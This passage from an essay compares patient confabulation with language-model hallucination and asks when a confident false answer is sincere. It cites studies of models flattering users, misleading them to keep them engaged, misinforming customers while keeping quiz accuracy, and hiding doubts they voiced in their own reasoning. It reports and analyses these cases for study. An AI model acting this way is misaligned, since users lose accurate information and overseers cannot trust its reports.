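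In their example, a model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have no accurate information and be completing a familiar pattern. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may make the false claim to serve a goal, such as keeping the user engaged. The words are the same in each case, so telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as whether the claim changes when the incentives change.

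The classification helps in choosing a remedy. Better training signals may reduce errors that are side effects of training, but a model that misleads in pursuit of a goal needs constraints on its goals as well. The broad definition also exposes gaps in testing. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues reviewed tested whether models state falsehoods, but only 18% tested whether they leave out something relevant, such as their own uncertainty.

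As an account of sincerity, however, Shi and colleagues' definition has the awkward result that confabulating patients count as deceivers. The patient MG convinced a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and patients like him regularly mislead people who don't know them. By this definition, the care aides who called Mr A a liar would have been half right. The word "confabulation" exists largely to prevent that conclusion. Shi and colleagues say their aim is operational, not philosophical, which is reasonable for people who design tests, but "behavioural deception" will suggest blame to most readers.

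### A sign of ignorance that the answer leaves out

Most of these disputes concern a case that the wording of an answer can't settle. Two models could give the same definite answer, that Kalai's birthday is 3 July. In one, nothing about the internal activity distinguishes this answer from a well-founded one. In the other, the activity reliably differs when the model lacks a fact.

A model with no internal sign that its answer is wrong makes something closer to a sincere error. It has no warning that it could have passed on to the user, much as C has no feeling that anything is missing. Qwen3-1.7B comes close to this, since Kazei found no distinctive internal pattern behind its wrong answers.

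A model with an internal sign of its uncertainty looks more like someone who misreports how sure they are. DeVilling shows how large the effect of this misreporting can be even if the internal estimates are perfect. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 70% confidence in each and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states all 50 answers without hedging, the user has no warning about the 15 errors. Shi and colleagues' taxonomy has separate categories for claiming false certainty and for failing to mention a gap in knowledge, and both can occur without any intention to mislead.

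Whether a model "has" such a sign is less clear than it sounds, as patients help to show. Some people deny their paralysis even though their brains seem to register something about it. Clinicians don't call them liars, because there is little reason to think they could report the information if they chose to. A denial is insincere only if the speaker can use the information in deciding what to say, so its presence somewhere in the system isn't enough.

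The same reasoning applies when a model contains the right answer but gives a wrong one, as with the semantic illusions in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* People who fall for the question about Moses and the ark are sincere, even though they too have the correct information.

For models, this suggests that evidence of misreporting varies in strength. A separate program that can detect from a model's activity that a question is unanswerable shows only that the information is present. An intervention that changes whether the model abstains shows that the information can affect the answer. The evidence is stronger still when the model expresses the doubt in another setting. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants kept much of their accuracy in a quiz while misinforming customers, and the Qwen model in *TRAPSBench* sometimes wrote a doubt in its reasoning but left it out of its answer.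 These answers are hard to call sincere errors in any sense that also applies to C.

The confessions of OpenAI's specially trained GPT-5 are harder to interpret. The information may have been available to the model all along, or the new training may have made it available. Whether a model gives up an answer under pressure is no better a test, since models give up correct answers too.

One category covers both C and some models, but "sincere" is too strong a name for it. A sincere statement expresses a belief, and DeepSeek-V3 probably had no belief about Kalai's birthday. C and these models both give an ill-grounded answer as fact, with no intention to deceive and no usable information that the answer is ill-grounded. A model that can report its doubt in one setting but omits it in another falls outside this category, even if it has no intentions at all.

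### Who is responsible for a confident guess

Nobody trained C to answer confidently, but developers choose what to reward in a model, and common ways of grading models favour guessing over admitting ignorance. Pantsar and Fabry argue against the bullshit view that developers' attitudes can't explain what a chatbot's mistakes are. This is fair as a point about explanation, because a careless company and a dishonest one could train a model in the same way. But developers can be responsible for a chatbot's mistakes even if their attitudes don't explain them, just as a manufacturer can be responsible for a faulty brake that has no attitudes.

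What the developer could have done depends partly on whether the model has an internal sign that it doesn't know the answer. If it has none, the developer may need to create one through new training or give the model an outside source of facts. If it has one but its answers don't reflect it, the problem is easier to fix and the developer has less of an excuse. Training that weakens the link between the sign and the answer, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment, is worse still, even if the developer only wanted to satisfy customers.

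Developers also can't plead ignorance for long. Bortolotti describes a company director who learns about implicit bias at a workshop but refuses to accept that it affects her own hiring decisions, because she sees herself as fair. She has the information, but her motives keep her from using it. A developer who knows that a grading scheme rewards guessing, and keeps it because the resulting scores look good, is in much the same position. The director may still be sincere when she says she chose the best candidate, but few people would think her sincerity excuses her.

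This doesn't make the developer responsible for every false answer. Pantsar and Fabry think that it is impossible to remove all factual mistakes from a system trained on so much text, and that users share the job of dealing with them. But users can do this only if a guess looks different from a well-founded answer, which is largely up to the developer.
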